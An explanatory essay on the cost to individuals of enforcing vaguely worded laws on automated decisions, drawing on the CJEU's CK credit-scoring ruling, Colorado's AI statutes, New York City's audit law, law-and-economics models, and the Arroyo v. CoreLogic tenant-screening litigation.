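# Can people harmed by AI decisions afford to enforce vague accountability laws?

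## What makes an AI obligation vague, and who is allowed to enforce it?

Companies and public bodies use software to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a flat or an insurance policy. Many European and US laws on these decisions state the company's duty in general terms, such as taking reasonable care or giving meaningful information. Regulators and courts later work out what those terms require, one dispute at a time. Each dispute costs money, and sometimes the person the software turned down has to pay.

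An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer identified in court papers only as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, as an adviser to the court noted in an opinion on the case. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which governs how organisations handle personal data, she could ask for an explanation, complain to a regulator or sue. Asking was free, because the European Union forbids companies to charge for ordinary requests of this kind. The law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it took a ruling from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in February 2025 to determine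 what those words required. How far anyone in her position can get depends on how definite the law's wording is and whom the law allows to enforce it.

### Rules and standards on a Montana highway

Speed limits show the difference in wording. A posted limit of 75 is a bright-line rule, meaning a legal duty whose requirements the lawmaker fixes in advance, so anyone with a radar gun can detect a breach without weighing the circumstances. A duty to drive no faster than is reasonable is an open-ended standard, which is worded generally and leaves somebody to decide what it requires case by case, after the event.

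Montana has tried both. It had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law from 1955 until the national 55 mph limit arrived in 1974, and returned to it in 1995 after the national limit ended, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, from the local radio station 930 KMPT. In March 1996 a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph. The day was clear and there was almost no traffic. The road was dry but narrow and hilly, with no shoulders. The patrolman ticketed Stanko, two juries in turn convicted him, and he appealed.

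In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed clause of a state traffic statute as void for vagueness, because drivers had no fair notice of the limit and policemen, judges and juries were left to invent one. The statute listed factors to consider, among them traffic, brakes, the grade of the road and the view ahead, but gave them no weights. The court observed that working out a safe speed from such a list requires calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do. At the hearing, a judge asked the state's attorney general how fast someone could drive a car in good condition on a clear, dry, quiet interstate and be certain of obeying the law. The attorney general could not give a number, and neither had the patrolman. The answer would depend on the place and, in the end, on the officer's discretion, and Montana had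 about 190 officers on the road.

Montana set numeric speed limits in 1999. The Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* gives the new top speed on interstates as 75 mph, day and night. The state also brought back the general duty to drive at a speed that suits the conditions. Under that duty, 55 mph may be lawful on a sunny day and unlawful in a winter storm, according to the drivers' guide *Montana's Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties*. This is a fair argument for standards, since a fixed limit cannot adjust to the weather.

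An important difference between Stanko's case and CK's is that the law threatened to punish Stanko, and the constitution protects people in that position from vague criminal laws. Someone turned down by an automated system is instead trying to enforce the law. She has to prove what the standard required of the company and that the company fell short, and the doctrine that protected Stanko doesn't help her with either. Companies can use his argument, though. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general to block a state AI law, alleging that the law's central term, "algorithmic discrimination", was unconstitutionally vague, the business news site CFO Dive reported.

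Most legal duties are neither as specific as a numerical limit nor as vague as a single adjective. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) place specific rules and general principles at opposite ends of a spectrum. Specific rules are easier to enforce but date quickly and can encourage box-ticking, while general principles adapt better but give less certainty and cost more to enforce. For companies that build the most advanced AI systems, they favour starting with principles under close supervision and becoming more specific over time. They base this advice on seven stated assumptions, one of which is that these developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, but none concerns whether a private individual could. A regulator with investigators on its payroll may be able to bear the extra cost of enforcing a principle, but it is much less clear that CK could.

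### Where the vagueness lies

A law on automated decisions can be vague about three things: the duty (what the company must do), the scope (which systems and decisions the law covers) and the remedy (what the affected person gets when the company fails).

"Reasonable care" is a vague duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers, the organisations that build or supply an AI system, and deployers, the organisations that use one on people, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. A court applying that phrase would have had to decide which risks a company ought to have foreseen, how much testing was enough, and what the company should have done if it found a gap between older and younger applicants, for example. If a deployer met the law's other requirements, the court would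 presume reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. But one of those requirements was a risk management programme that itself had to be "reasonable" for a company of that size and complexity, so a court would still have had to decide what was reasonable. Colorado repealed the law in May 2026, weeks before its start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so no court ever decided these questions.

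The duty in CK's case is to provide "meaningful information", which could mean the scoring formula, a list of the factors that counted, or an account of how those factors produced this particular refusal. A court must also decide how much a company may withhold as a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must enable the person to understand the automated decision and to challenge it. This standard is much more definite than "meaningful", but somebody still has to apply it to each explanation a company sends out.

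Vague scope can also make a clear duty hard to enforce. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and requires them to notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. Those requirements are easy to check, but they apply only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". If a recruiter sees a score beside each CV but says she read every CV herself, it is unclear whether the score substantially assisted her. If it did not, the employer owed no audit and no notice.

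Even a seemingly precise word like "solely" can be vague. The European Union gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A court must still decide whether "solely" covers a decision that an employee approves after glancing at a screen, and whether losing a €10 phone contract is significant enough to count.

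Remedies can be just as vague. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the 2024 law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets a person who receives an adverse decision ask for a human to reconsider it, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the company knows what a review would cost. The European Union's GDPR lets anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" from a breach claim compensation. CK would have needed to show what harm, financial or otherwise, she suffered from being refused a phone contract before a court could set an amount.

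### Who may act

A person with a complaint of this sort has up to four routes, depending on the law.

The most direct way for a harmed person to enforce an AI obligation is to sue. This requires a private right of action, which is a legal right for the person affected by a breach of the law to sue over it. The GDPR contains one, and claimants can normally use it in the courts of the country where they live. In the United States, the right to sue depends on the statute. Long-standing laws against employment discrimination let a rejected applicant sue. The Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal law against deceptive business practices, does not let victims sue, while state consumer protection laws do, as Dickinson (2024) points out in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*. New York City's audit law leaves enforcement to the city's lawyers and preserves any rights to sue that candidates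 already have.

People with similar claims can sometimes sue jointly and share the cost. The two main American forms are the collective action, which each person must opt into, and the class action, which in damages cases usually includes everyone in the group who does not opt out. The nearest equivalent under the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for her, and to claim compensation where national law allows it. Member states may also let these organisations act without anyone's authorisation, but this provision does not cover compensation claims. Companies can use contracts to block joint suits. Dickinson describes online sellers whose terms of service send each customer to individual arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court, and rule out class claims.

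A third route is a complaint to a regulator. Every EU country has a data protection authority, which must accept complaints under the GDPR and keep the complainant informed of their progress. If the authority does not handle the complaint, or sends no update within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court. The authority pays for most of the investigation. It can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the rules on automated decisions. The complainant receives none of the fine, and the European Union states explicitly that anyone seeking compensation must go to court.

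If a law gives people harmed by AI decisions no right to sue and no complaint procedure, they depend on an official to act. Under Colorado's 2026 law, only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify and explain. A refused applicant can write to that office, but the act gives them no way to compel it to do anything. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the law's first year. Existing discrimination law still applies, so an applicant who suspects bias can sue under that, but the claim carries a heavier burden of proof.

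A person who files a complaint or waits for an attorney general to act is relying on public enforcement, meaning enforcement by a regulator or attorney general, whether or not anyone has complained. This spares her most of the expense but also takes away most of her control. Online fraud reports to the Federal Trade Commission rose from 181,297 in 2019 to 358,882 in 2023, and Dickinson says the agency can pursue a few dozen cases a year. Fraud reports are an imperfect guide to automated refusals, since many concern swindlers whom no agency could find. But an agency that receives hundreds of thousands of reports will leave nearly all of them unaddressed.

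### Who pays for the lawyers

Enforcement cost is everything a person or an authority spends to establish a breach and obtain a remedy. It includes time, lawyers, expert witnesses, court fees and the risk of having to pay the other side. Vague wording tends to raise this cost because each unclear term gives the parties one more thing to argue about. How the cost is divided between the two sides depends on the country and the statute.

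In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. In England and most of continental Europe the loser pays a large part of the winner's costs as well. Some statutes depart from the local custom with fee shifting, which makes one side pay the other's legal costs. Fee shifting is one-way when only a winning claimant benefits. American employment discrimination law comes close to this. A losing employer ordinarily pays the worker's lawyers, while a losing worker pays the employer's only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless.

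A contingency fee is a private agreement between client and lawyer that can be combined with any of these rules. The lawyer takes a share of the award, often about a third, and nothing if the case fails. Contingency fees are common in the United States, but many European countries restrict them.

Take an invented claim worth $10,000, on which each side spends $15,000 in legal costs. Leaving aside court fees, and assuming that a winner who can recover costs recovers all of them, the claimant ends up as follows:

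| Arrangement | If the claimant wins | If the claimant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | loses $5,000 | loses $15,000 |
| Loser pays both sides' costs | gains $10,000 | loses $30,000 |
| One-way fee shifting | gains $10,000 | loses $15,000 |
| Contingency fee of one third, each side paying its own costs | gains $6,667 | pays nothing |

Under the ordinary American arrangement, the claimant loses money even after winning. Under loser-pays, a win is worthwhile but a loss is ruinous, which is hard on anyone whose case depends on a word no court has interpreted. Few lawyers would take the case for a contingency fee, though it looks like the kindest of the four arrangements, because they would be doing $15,000 worth of work for at most $3,333. Contingency fees suit large claims, or many small ones that a lawyer can combine. They can also work for a single modest claim if the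 statute adds one-way fee shifting, because the lawyer can then recover a full fee from the employer after a win. The lawyer still gets nothing after a loss, and so has good reason to turn away clients whose cases are uncertain.

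## Why would a vague obligation cost the harmed person more?

Whether a law sets a precise rule or a vague standard largely determines who pays to work out what it requires. Legislators who write a rule do that work once, with public money. Under a standard, companies, claimants and judges may have to do it again in each dispute.

### One bill for the legislature, another for each dispute

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two kinds of law. Rules usually cost more to create, because legislators must find out beforehand what conduct to require. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging what they did. A rule costs the same to write however often people use it, so rules have the advantage when the conduct is frequent and the cases are alike enough for one rule to suit them.

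The argument fits into an inequality. Let R be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, A the extra cost of applying the standard instead of the rule on one occasion, and n the number of occasions. The rule is cheaper overall when

n × A > R

Suppose a rule costs $5 million more to write than a standard because it takes more research and consultation, but each dispute costs the two sides and the court a total of $100,000 more under the standard. With these invented numbers, the rule is cheaper overall if more than 50 disputes arise.

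The case for a precise rule over a vague standard depends on n, the number of times somebody has to apply the law. A recruitment tool may screen millions of applications, but most of its decisions never lead anyone to apply the law. A company may ask whether its tool meets the standard once for each new version, and a court asks once per lawsuit. If a single lawsuit could settle the question for everybody the tool rejected, a million decisions might need only one ruling. The number is much larger if every applicant has to sue alone, and larger still if it includes applicants who never sue but want to know whether they could. An applicant entitled to a notice ten business days before an employer uses a tool can check her inbox, but if she is entitled to reasonable care, she needs a lawyer to tell her whether she received it.

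The other condition is that the cases resemble each other. A CV screener for nurses and a credit check for phone contracts raise different questions, and legislators who want a rule for each have to pay R twice. Technology also changes, and a rule that goes out of date in two years can recover its cost only from the disputes in those two years. The most advanced AI systems are roughly in this position, and Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles for them. They assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules and can more easily judge a developer's practices than prescribe them. R is high for these systems, and n is low because few companies build them. Far more organisations screen job applicants or score borrowers, and they do so in fairly similar ways, so the case for rules is stronger there.

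Kaplow also distinguished when a law gets its content from how simple it is. A forty-page testing protocol is a rule if legislators settle it in advance, even though an applicant would need an expert to tell whether the company had followed it. A rule therefore helps her only if she can cheaply check whether the company followed it.

The inequality compares total costs, regardless of who pays them. If only 20 disputes arise in the example above, the standard is $3 million cheaper in total and, on Kaplow's reasoning, the better choice. But if $55,000 of the extra $100,000 per dispute falls on the claimant, the public saves $5 million while each of the 20 claimants has to find another $55,000 or give up. A legislature with a tight budget may find that attractive, and the claimants' costs won't appear in any estimate of what the law costs the state.

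### The decision to sue

Whether a claimant can afford to go ahead depends on her chance of winning, what she would win and what she would spend. Before suing, she can estimate what the case is worth to her on average:

expected value = p(D + sC) − C − (1 − p)L

Here p is her chance of winning, D is the damages, C is what she spends on her own side, s is the share of C she recovers if she wins, and L is what she would owe the other side if she lost. She spends C whether she wins or loses. If she wins, she receives D and recovers sC. If she loses, with probability 1 − p, she also pays L.

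In this invented example, a rejected applicant would receive $30,000 if she won, and each side pays its own lawyers, so s and L are both zero. Under a rule, she needs to prove something like a missing audit or notice. Her chance of winning is 0.8 and her costs are $5,000, so the case is worth 0.8 × $30,000 − $5,000, or $19,000. Under a standard, she needs to prove that the company did not take reasonable care. Her chance is 0.4 and her costs are $60,000, so the case is worth 0.4 × $30,000 − $60,000, a loss of $48,000. Even if she were certain to win, her costs would exceed the award by $30,000.

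A negative-value claim is a valid claim that costs more to pursue than it is expected to return. One-way fee shifting would only halve this claimant's expected loss. With s = 1, the expected value of the case is 0.4 × $90,000 − $60,000 = −$24,000.

A standard makes her case both less certain and more expensive. To separate the two effects, the table adds a cheap case with an uncertain outcome and an expensive case that she will probably win. The last column assumes that the loser pays both sides' costs in full and that the company spends as much as she does.

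| Case | Chance of winning | Her costs | Each side pays its own | One-way fee shifting | Loser pays both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.8 | $5,000 | +$19,000 | +$23,000 | +$22,000 |
| Cheap but uncertain | 0.4 | $5,000 | +$7,000 | +$9,000 | +$6,000 |
| Expensive but probable | 0.8 | $60,000 | −$36,000 | +$12,000 | $0 |
| Standard | 0.4 | $60,000 | −$48,000 | −$24,000 | −$60,000 |

When each side pays its own costs, even a strong case is not worth bringing if those costs are too high, while an uncertain one can be if they are low. Under one-way fee shifting, a harmed person who wins also recovers her costs, so whether she should sue depends more on how predictable the legal standard is. With $60,000 of costs and $30,000 of damages, she needs a two-thirds chance of winning to break even, and few lawyers could promise her those odds on a phrase that no court has interpreted. Under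 loser-pays, she needs an 80% chance if the defendant's costs are also $60,000, and a weak case leaves her worse off than it would with no cost recovery at all.

### What an algorithm adds to the bill

Nobody has measured the gap between $5,000 and $60,000 for AI laws, but some of it would come from gathering and disputing evidence. To prove that a company took too little care with a screening tool, a claimant must first find out what the tool did. In an American suit she would do this through discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents and data. If the company licensed the tool, she also has to get information from the developer, which may fight hard to keep its methods from competitors. She then needs an expert to test the tool or explain it, and the company will hire its own expert to dispute her expert's method.

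An open-ended standard also requires deciding what a careful company would have done instead, such as whether it would have tested for another month or used a different model that was slightly worse at predicting performance. The answer depends partly on what those alternatives would have cost. The company knows this much better than the harmed person does, and it has an incentive to make them look expensive.

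Expenses like these can turn a good claim into a negative-value one. Legal scholarship on AI lawsuits gives the example of a valid, provable claim for $100,000, which is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate but not if it costs $200,000. The loss in such a case could be most of a year's salary, far more than the trivial sums people often associate with negative-value claims, such as a $20 overcharge.

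Vague wording accounts for only part of the claimant's cost. A precise rule about the inner workings of a model would also require her to hire an expert. Precision saves her the most money when she can see the breach without inspecting the model, as with a missing notice. Software may be easier to sue over than people in one respect, because a court can examine one tool where it might otherwise have to examine hundreds of managers, each with their own habits, and an expert can run the same CV through the tool twice with only the name changed. This helps most when claimants can share the expert's bill, which depends on whether a court lets them sue together.

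### Opponents who expect to be back

Galanter (1974) argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* that the two sides usually face different sorts of decisions, which the formula ignores. Galanter divided the users of courts into one-shotters, who go rarely, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases over time. A person injured in a car crash is a one-shotter and the insurance company is a repeat player. A rejected job applicant is also a one-shotter, while a large employer, or a developer whose tool screens applicants for many employers, has good reason to expect more claims.

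Galanter listed nine advantages of repeat players, and several matter more when a duty is vague. Repeat players write the form contracts and build up the record before a dispute starts, so a company can document its care for years before any applicant complains, and that file will be evidence of what was reasonable. They also have specialists and low start-up costs for each case, so the company's lawyers can reuse an argument about what is "reasonable" that a claimant's lawyer has to prepare from scratch.

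They can also take risks on individual cases. An insurer that defends thousands of claims need not worry about losing one, but a one-shotter with a lot at stake tends to choose whatever avoids the worst outcome, even if a riskier choice would pay better on average. With one-way fee shifting, the expensive but probable case in the table is worth $12,000 to the claimant on average, but it carries a one in five chance of losing $60,000. Many people would sensibly refuse that risk, so the formula probably overstates how many would sue.

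Galanter's most important point here is that repeat players can litigate for favourable rules as well as for money, because a court's interpretation of the law will govern their later cases. Galanter took an example from Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of a federal law that let car dealers sue manufacturers for failing to act in good faith, a duty about as open-ended as reasonable care. Dealers wanted money, and lawyers working for a contingency fee could invest only so much time in a case. Manufacturers wanted guidelines for their field staff, so it could make sense for them to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. They could also choose which cases reached a judge, by fighting those where the facts were bad for the dealer and settling those where the facts were good. Macaulay concluded that this produced a run of decisions favourable to the manufacturers.

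The same reasoning applies to a company that expects 50 more claims like our applicant's. Suppose a ruling in its favour would cut each later claimant's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.2. At $30,000 a claim, the ruling would save the company an expected $300,000. It can reasonably spend several times the amount in dispute on the first case. The claimant has to answer whatever the company's lawyers file, so her $60,000 cost depends partly on how much the company chooses to spend.

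Galanter called these arguments speculative and conceded that parties disagree about what the rules are in only a small fraction of lawsuits. That fraction should be much larger, at least for some years, under a new AI law whose main terms no court has interpreted. Galanter also wrote that one-shotters have an advantage, because they can fight as hard as they like without fearing reprisals next time. This probably helps a rejected job applicant less than it helps a crash victim, because the applicant may want to work in the same industry, and the next employer may use the same tool.

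*A Classic at 25*, a later reassessment, calls Galanter's article in some ways a period piece, from a time when much of the best research on law and society centred on courts. It argues that success in court has relatively little to do with how powerful parties do so well in social life. The objection is fair, and it makes the applicant's position look worse. Most of an employer's power lies in deciding whom to interview and what to tell the rest. Someone who never learns that software rejected her will never calculate what a claim is worth. Galanter made a similar remark in a footnote, that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up.

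### Who pays for the first ruling?

When a court decides what a vague term means, everyone whose case depends on that term can use the decision. Precedent, a decision that guides later courts, is close to what economists call a public good, which nobody can be shut out of and which one person can use without leaving less for others. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on CK's refused phone contract applies across the EU, so people who ask for explanations of automated decisions can rely on it without having paid towards the case.

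Markets tend to supply too little of a public good, because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Our applicant expects to lose $48,000. Suppose that a ruling in her favour would raise the next claimant's chance of winning to 0.7 and cut that claimant's costs to $20,000. Later claims would then be worth $1,000 each to people who would otherwise have recovered nothing. A hundred of them would gain $100,000 in total, more than twice the first applicant's expected loss. None of them has any reason to go first, and she cannot charge them for doing so.

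The company does not have this problem, since it will be the defendant in the later cases and will keep much of the benefit of any favourable ruling. It can also prevent a ruling by settling. If it offers the first applicant $20,000 when she faces an expected loss of $48,000, she would be unwise to refuse. The term then stays undefined for the next applicant. Galanter expected precedents to favour repeat players because one-shotters should be willing to give up the chance of making good law in return for money.

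Some claimants will refuse to settle. Galanter reported a survey of how Detroit residents wanted their most serious problem resolved. Among those whose problem was discrimination, 31 per cent said they wanted justice or vindication of their legal rights, compared with 4 per cent for expensive purchases and none for disputes between landlords and tenants. Most people with a discrimination complaint still wanted a practical solution, but this group should be the least willing to settle, and so should produce more rulings than the formula predicts. Settlements can also provide some information. Galanter had heard that lawyers in car accident cases knew enough about each other's settlements to treat them almost as precedents, though that is harder if the terms are confidential.

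The value of a first ruling also depends on its content. If a court decides that no careful company would use a hiring tool without testing it for age bias, later applicants know what to look for. They learn very little from a verdict that one particular company took too little care with one particular tool, and they will have to pay for their own experts. The first claimant may also lose, which leaves later applicants in a worse position because of a case in which they had no say.

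### When vagueness hurts the company instead

Companies dislike vague duties too. A company that is unsure what the law requires might take more care than it has to, and applicants would benefit without suing. Calfee and Craswell (1985) explain when this happens in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

In their model, a company chooses how much risk to impose on others. Their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields, but it could equally be an employer deciding how much to test a hiring tool. More risk earns or saves the company money and causes more harm. The best level for society is the one at which the company's gain from a little more risk would equal the added harm to everyone else. The company chooses its level of risk before a court decides how much the law allowed. If the company went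 over the limit, it pays for all the harm.

Let H be the harm at the best level of risk and F the chance that a court would hold the company liable at that level. A small step up in risk increases the harm by H′ and the chance of liability by F′. Calfee and Craswell showed that the company's gain or loss from taking that step is

(1 − F)H′ − F′H

The company takes too much risk if the result is positive and too little if it is negative. The term (1 − F)H′ reflects the chance that the company won't have to pay for the harm, which encourages risk. The term F′H reflects that a slightly riskier company is slightly more likely to have to pay for all the harm, which encourages caution.

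Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is $1 million and F is 0.5. One more step of risk would save the company $20,000, cause $20,000 of extra harm and raise the chance of liability by three percentage points. The step would add $10,000 to the company's expected damages because the harm is greater, and $30,000 because liability is more likely. The company would pay $40,000 in expected damages to save $20,000, so it takes more care than is best for society.

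This result depends heavily on how courts calculate damages. If the company pays only for the harm beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused, F′H drops out of the expression. The step then adds only $10,000 to expected damages, and the company takes it. Calfee and Craswell found that under this kind of award, uncertainty can only make defendants take too little care. An employer comes close to this kind of award if it persuades a court that it would have rejected most of the applicants anyway.

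The model also assumes that a company held liable pays for all the harm, but that happens only if everyone it harmed claims. The arithmetic above suggests that many won't. If only one in ten sues, the same step adds about $4,000 to expected damages instead of $40,000, and the company saves $20,000 by taking it. To restore the right incentive, courts would have to halve damages if everyone sued and multiply them by five if one in ten did. The claimant's costs therefore affect the company's behaviour as well as her own. A vague duty can make a company cautious or careless, depending on whether it expects people to find enforcement too expensive.

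Vagueness may also give claimants some bargaining power. If the company spends $60,000 defending the applicant's case and she has a 0.4 chance of winning $30,000, it loses $72,000 on average by going to trial. Under the rule, it spends $5,000 and she has a 0.8 chance of winning, so it loses $29,000 on average. It should therefore be willing to pay far more to settle the vague claim, even though she is half as likely to win it. Galanter cited studies in which insurers overpaid small car accident claims and underpaid large ones, and suggested that the cost of handling small claims could explain the overpayment.

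But the company has to believe that she would go to trial, and a company that does the same calculation knows that she would lose $48,000 by doing so. Her threat becomes more believable as she spends money. Once she has spent $50,000 of her $60,000, it makes sense to go on, because she would be spending another $10,000 for an expected $12,000. A claimant with savings, or with a lawyer willing to carry the costs, can therefore push a company towards an early settlement, but one who would run out of money after the first $10,000 cannot. A company that faces such claims repeatedly may also refuse to settle as a matter of policy, because an easy settlement would attract the next claimant.

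The balance between these effects depends mostly on who was harmed and how much they lost. Companies have most reason to be overcautious when losses are large, victims know about them and lawyers will take the cases, such as when a tool wrongly rejects senior staff who can each claim several years' pay. Bargaining power should matter most for a claimant with backing, such as a union or a campaign group that wants a ruling and won't drop the case for money. For an individual with a modest loss, no outside funding and an untested legal term, the extra cost should outweigh the benefits of both company caution and bargaining power.

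Even a precise rule doesn't make the smallest losses worth taking to court. If a court would award CK €240, two years' payments on her €10-a-month phone contract, and she had the same 0.8 chance of winning as our applicant had under the precise rule, it would not be worth spending more than €192 on the case.

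## What does it cost one person to prove that an algorithm discriminated?

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked for a larger flat in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail, who was ready to leave his nursing home, could live with her. An accident the year before had left him with a brain injury, unable to walk or talk. The building's manager, WinnResidential, checked him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's program for searching criminal records, and refused him. Arroyo later sued CoreLogic, arguing that the program disadvantaged Latino applicants like her son. The federal trial judgment, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), sets out these facts. The case ended on appeal in February 2026.

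CrimSAFE is simple software by current standards. For each of 36 kinds of offence, the landlord enters how many years back the program should look, up to 99 for a conviction and seven for a charge. The program then reports whether it found a matching record. Someone turned down by a model that had learned its criteria from data would have to uncover more than Arroyo did.

### Finding out why

The report on Mikhail came back on 26 April 2016 marked "Record(s) Found". WinnResidential had set the program to hide the details from staff in the building, because its executives feared that commissions would influence leasing agents' decisions. The on-site manager, who couldn't see what the record was, told Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

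The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit and background reports, required the landlord to notify Mikhail of the refusal and gave him the right to request his file from CoreLogic. The family never received the notice. It would have referred them to CoreLogic but also stated that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not give specific reasons for it.

Arroyo phoned CoreLogic the next day and said she was the conservator of her son, Mikhail, meaning a court had appointed her to act for him. In June she returned the company's form incomplete, with a copy of her court certificate. The certificate was valid only with an impressed seal, and the copy didn't show one. In September an employee told her that CoreLogic needed a power of attorney, which Mikhail could not legally give. CoreLogic dropped that demand in mid-November, after she passed on a lawyer's advice. She sent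 the certificate again, still without a visible seal, and did not return three calls about it.

In late November she went to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit group, which took the matter up with WinnResidential. By 28 December she knew that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from before the accident. She sent the Pennsylvania court Mikhail's medical history, and in April 2017 it wrote to say that the charge was gone.

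It had taken her eight months to learn something that a WinnResidential executive could have looked up on the day of the refusal. Judges in both courts pointed out that she had caused some of the delay herself. But unlike many rejected applicants, she knew from the first day which company had done the screening. An employer that scores CVs with its own software can send a rejection without mentioning the software, unless a law such as New York City's requires notice. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and technology agency, NTIA, found that people harmed by AI systems may never bring a claim because it is hard to prove, or even recognize, that a system was involved. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told the agency that such a person may lack the facts even to begin a case.

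### The agency complaint

In February 2017, with the Center's help, Arroyo complained to Connecticut's human rights commission that the landlord had failed to accommodate Mikhail's disability. WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind the criminal record findings and trusted the results it paid for. The commission held a hearing on 13 June, and ten days later WinnResidential accepted Mikhail, almost 14 months after refusing him. In August it agreed to pay the claimants $50,000 and train its staff in fair housing law.

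The complaint took six months and accomplished far more than anything else the family did. But it concerned disability, and the parties settled it, so nobody had to decide whether CrimSAFE disadvantaged Latino applicants.

Federal housing law allowed Arroyo to go straight to court, but a rejected job applicant usually has to start with an agency. Before she can sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, she must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) or a state counterpart. Filing is free, but she has only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, and the time normally runs from the rejection even if she doesn't know that software was involved.

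Workers filed 91,503 charges with the EEOC in the 2025 financial year, according to the trade site HRMorning's *New EEOC Report*. The agency obtained $660 million for 17,680 people that year, $528 million of it without going to court. The law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell reports in *The EEOC's FY 2025 Performance Report* that the agency filed only 94 new lawsuits over discrimination itself, about one for every 970 new charges, and that the number of its field attorneys fell from 186 to 159. The federal government has also withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement, so an applicant whose evidence is statistical will probably have to pursue the case herself.

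The average payment is the best available guide to what a claim is worth. *EEOC Highlights Record-Breaking Results* (2026), by the staffing company FrankCrum, lists $27 million for 2,505 people through litigation and $104.6 million for 1,824 federal employees. The remaining 13,351 people shared the $528 million, an average of about $39,500 each. People who benefited from lawsuits received less, about $10,800 each on average, probably because one suit often covers many people with modest losses. A few large payments can raise these averages, which exclude private lawsuits and everyone who recovered nothing.

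These amounts also give some idea of which claims a lawyer would accept. A lawyer who takes a third of $39,500 earns about $13,200, which pays for 33 hours of work at an assumed $400 an hour. That is enough to prepare a charge and negotiate a settlement, but not to cover the trial Arroyo eventually had.

### The disparate impact test

An applicant who thinks a program discriminated against her usually has no evidence that anyone meant it to. She has to argue disparate impact, which means showing that a neutral practice had an unequal effect, without having to prove intent. The US Supreme Court established the idea in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises. The company required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement had little to do with job performance and held back a disproportionate number of Black employees, so the court ruled it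 illegal. It would have been lawful if the company had shown that the job required a diploma.

Courts now apply a three-step test. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes the housing version in Arroyo's case, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026). The claimant must first show that a particular practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest. If the defendant does so, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice could serve the same interest. Job cases follow much the same pattern, with the employer arguing that the practice is job-related and a business necessity.

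Claimants often begin the first step with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool passes 60 of 200 white applicants (30%) and 18 of 80 Black applicants (22.5%), the impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75.

Under the four-fifths guideline, a federal rule of thumb reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and generally don't regard a higher one that way. The tool's ratio is below 0.8, but it would have been 0.83 if the tool had passed two more Black applicants.

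The guideline allows for this. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. Statisticians handle the same problem by asking how often luck alone would produce so large a gap if the tool treated both groups alike:

| White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio | Chance of so large a gap by luck |
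|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 (30%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 0.75 | about 21% |
| 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 180 of 800 (22.5%) | 0.75 | under 0.01% |
| 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) | 0.90 | under 0.001% |

Courts often look for a gap that would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time. The first tool fails the four-fifths guideline, but its gap could easily be due to chance. The third tool passes the guideline, even though its gap is almost certainly real and about 300 Black applicants lost an opportunity because of it.

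The guideline is even less useful where a program turns away few people. CrimSAFE found disqualifying records for 2.2% of WinnResidential's applicants in 2018. Suppose, with invented rates, that it flagged 1.5% of white applicants and 5% of Latino applicants. Latino applicants would be more than three times as likely to be flagged, yet the impact ratio, which compares the shares not flagged, would be 95 ÷ 98.5, or 0.96. The agencies wrote the guideline for hiring, where most people are turned down.

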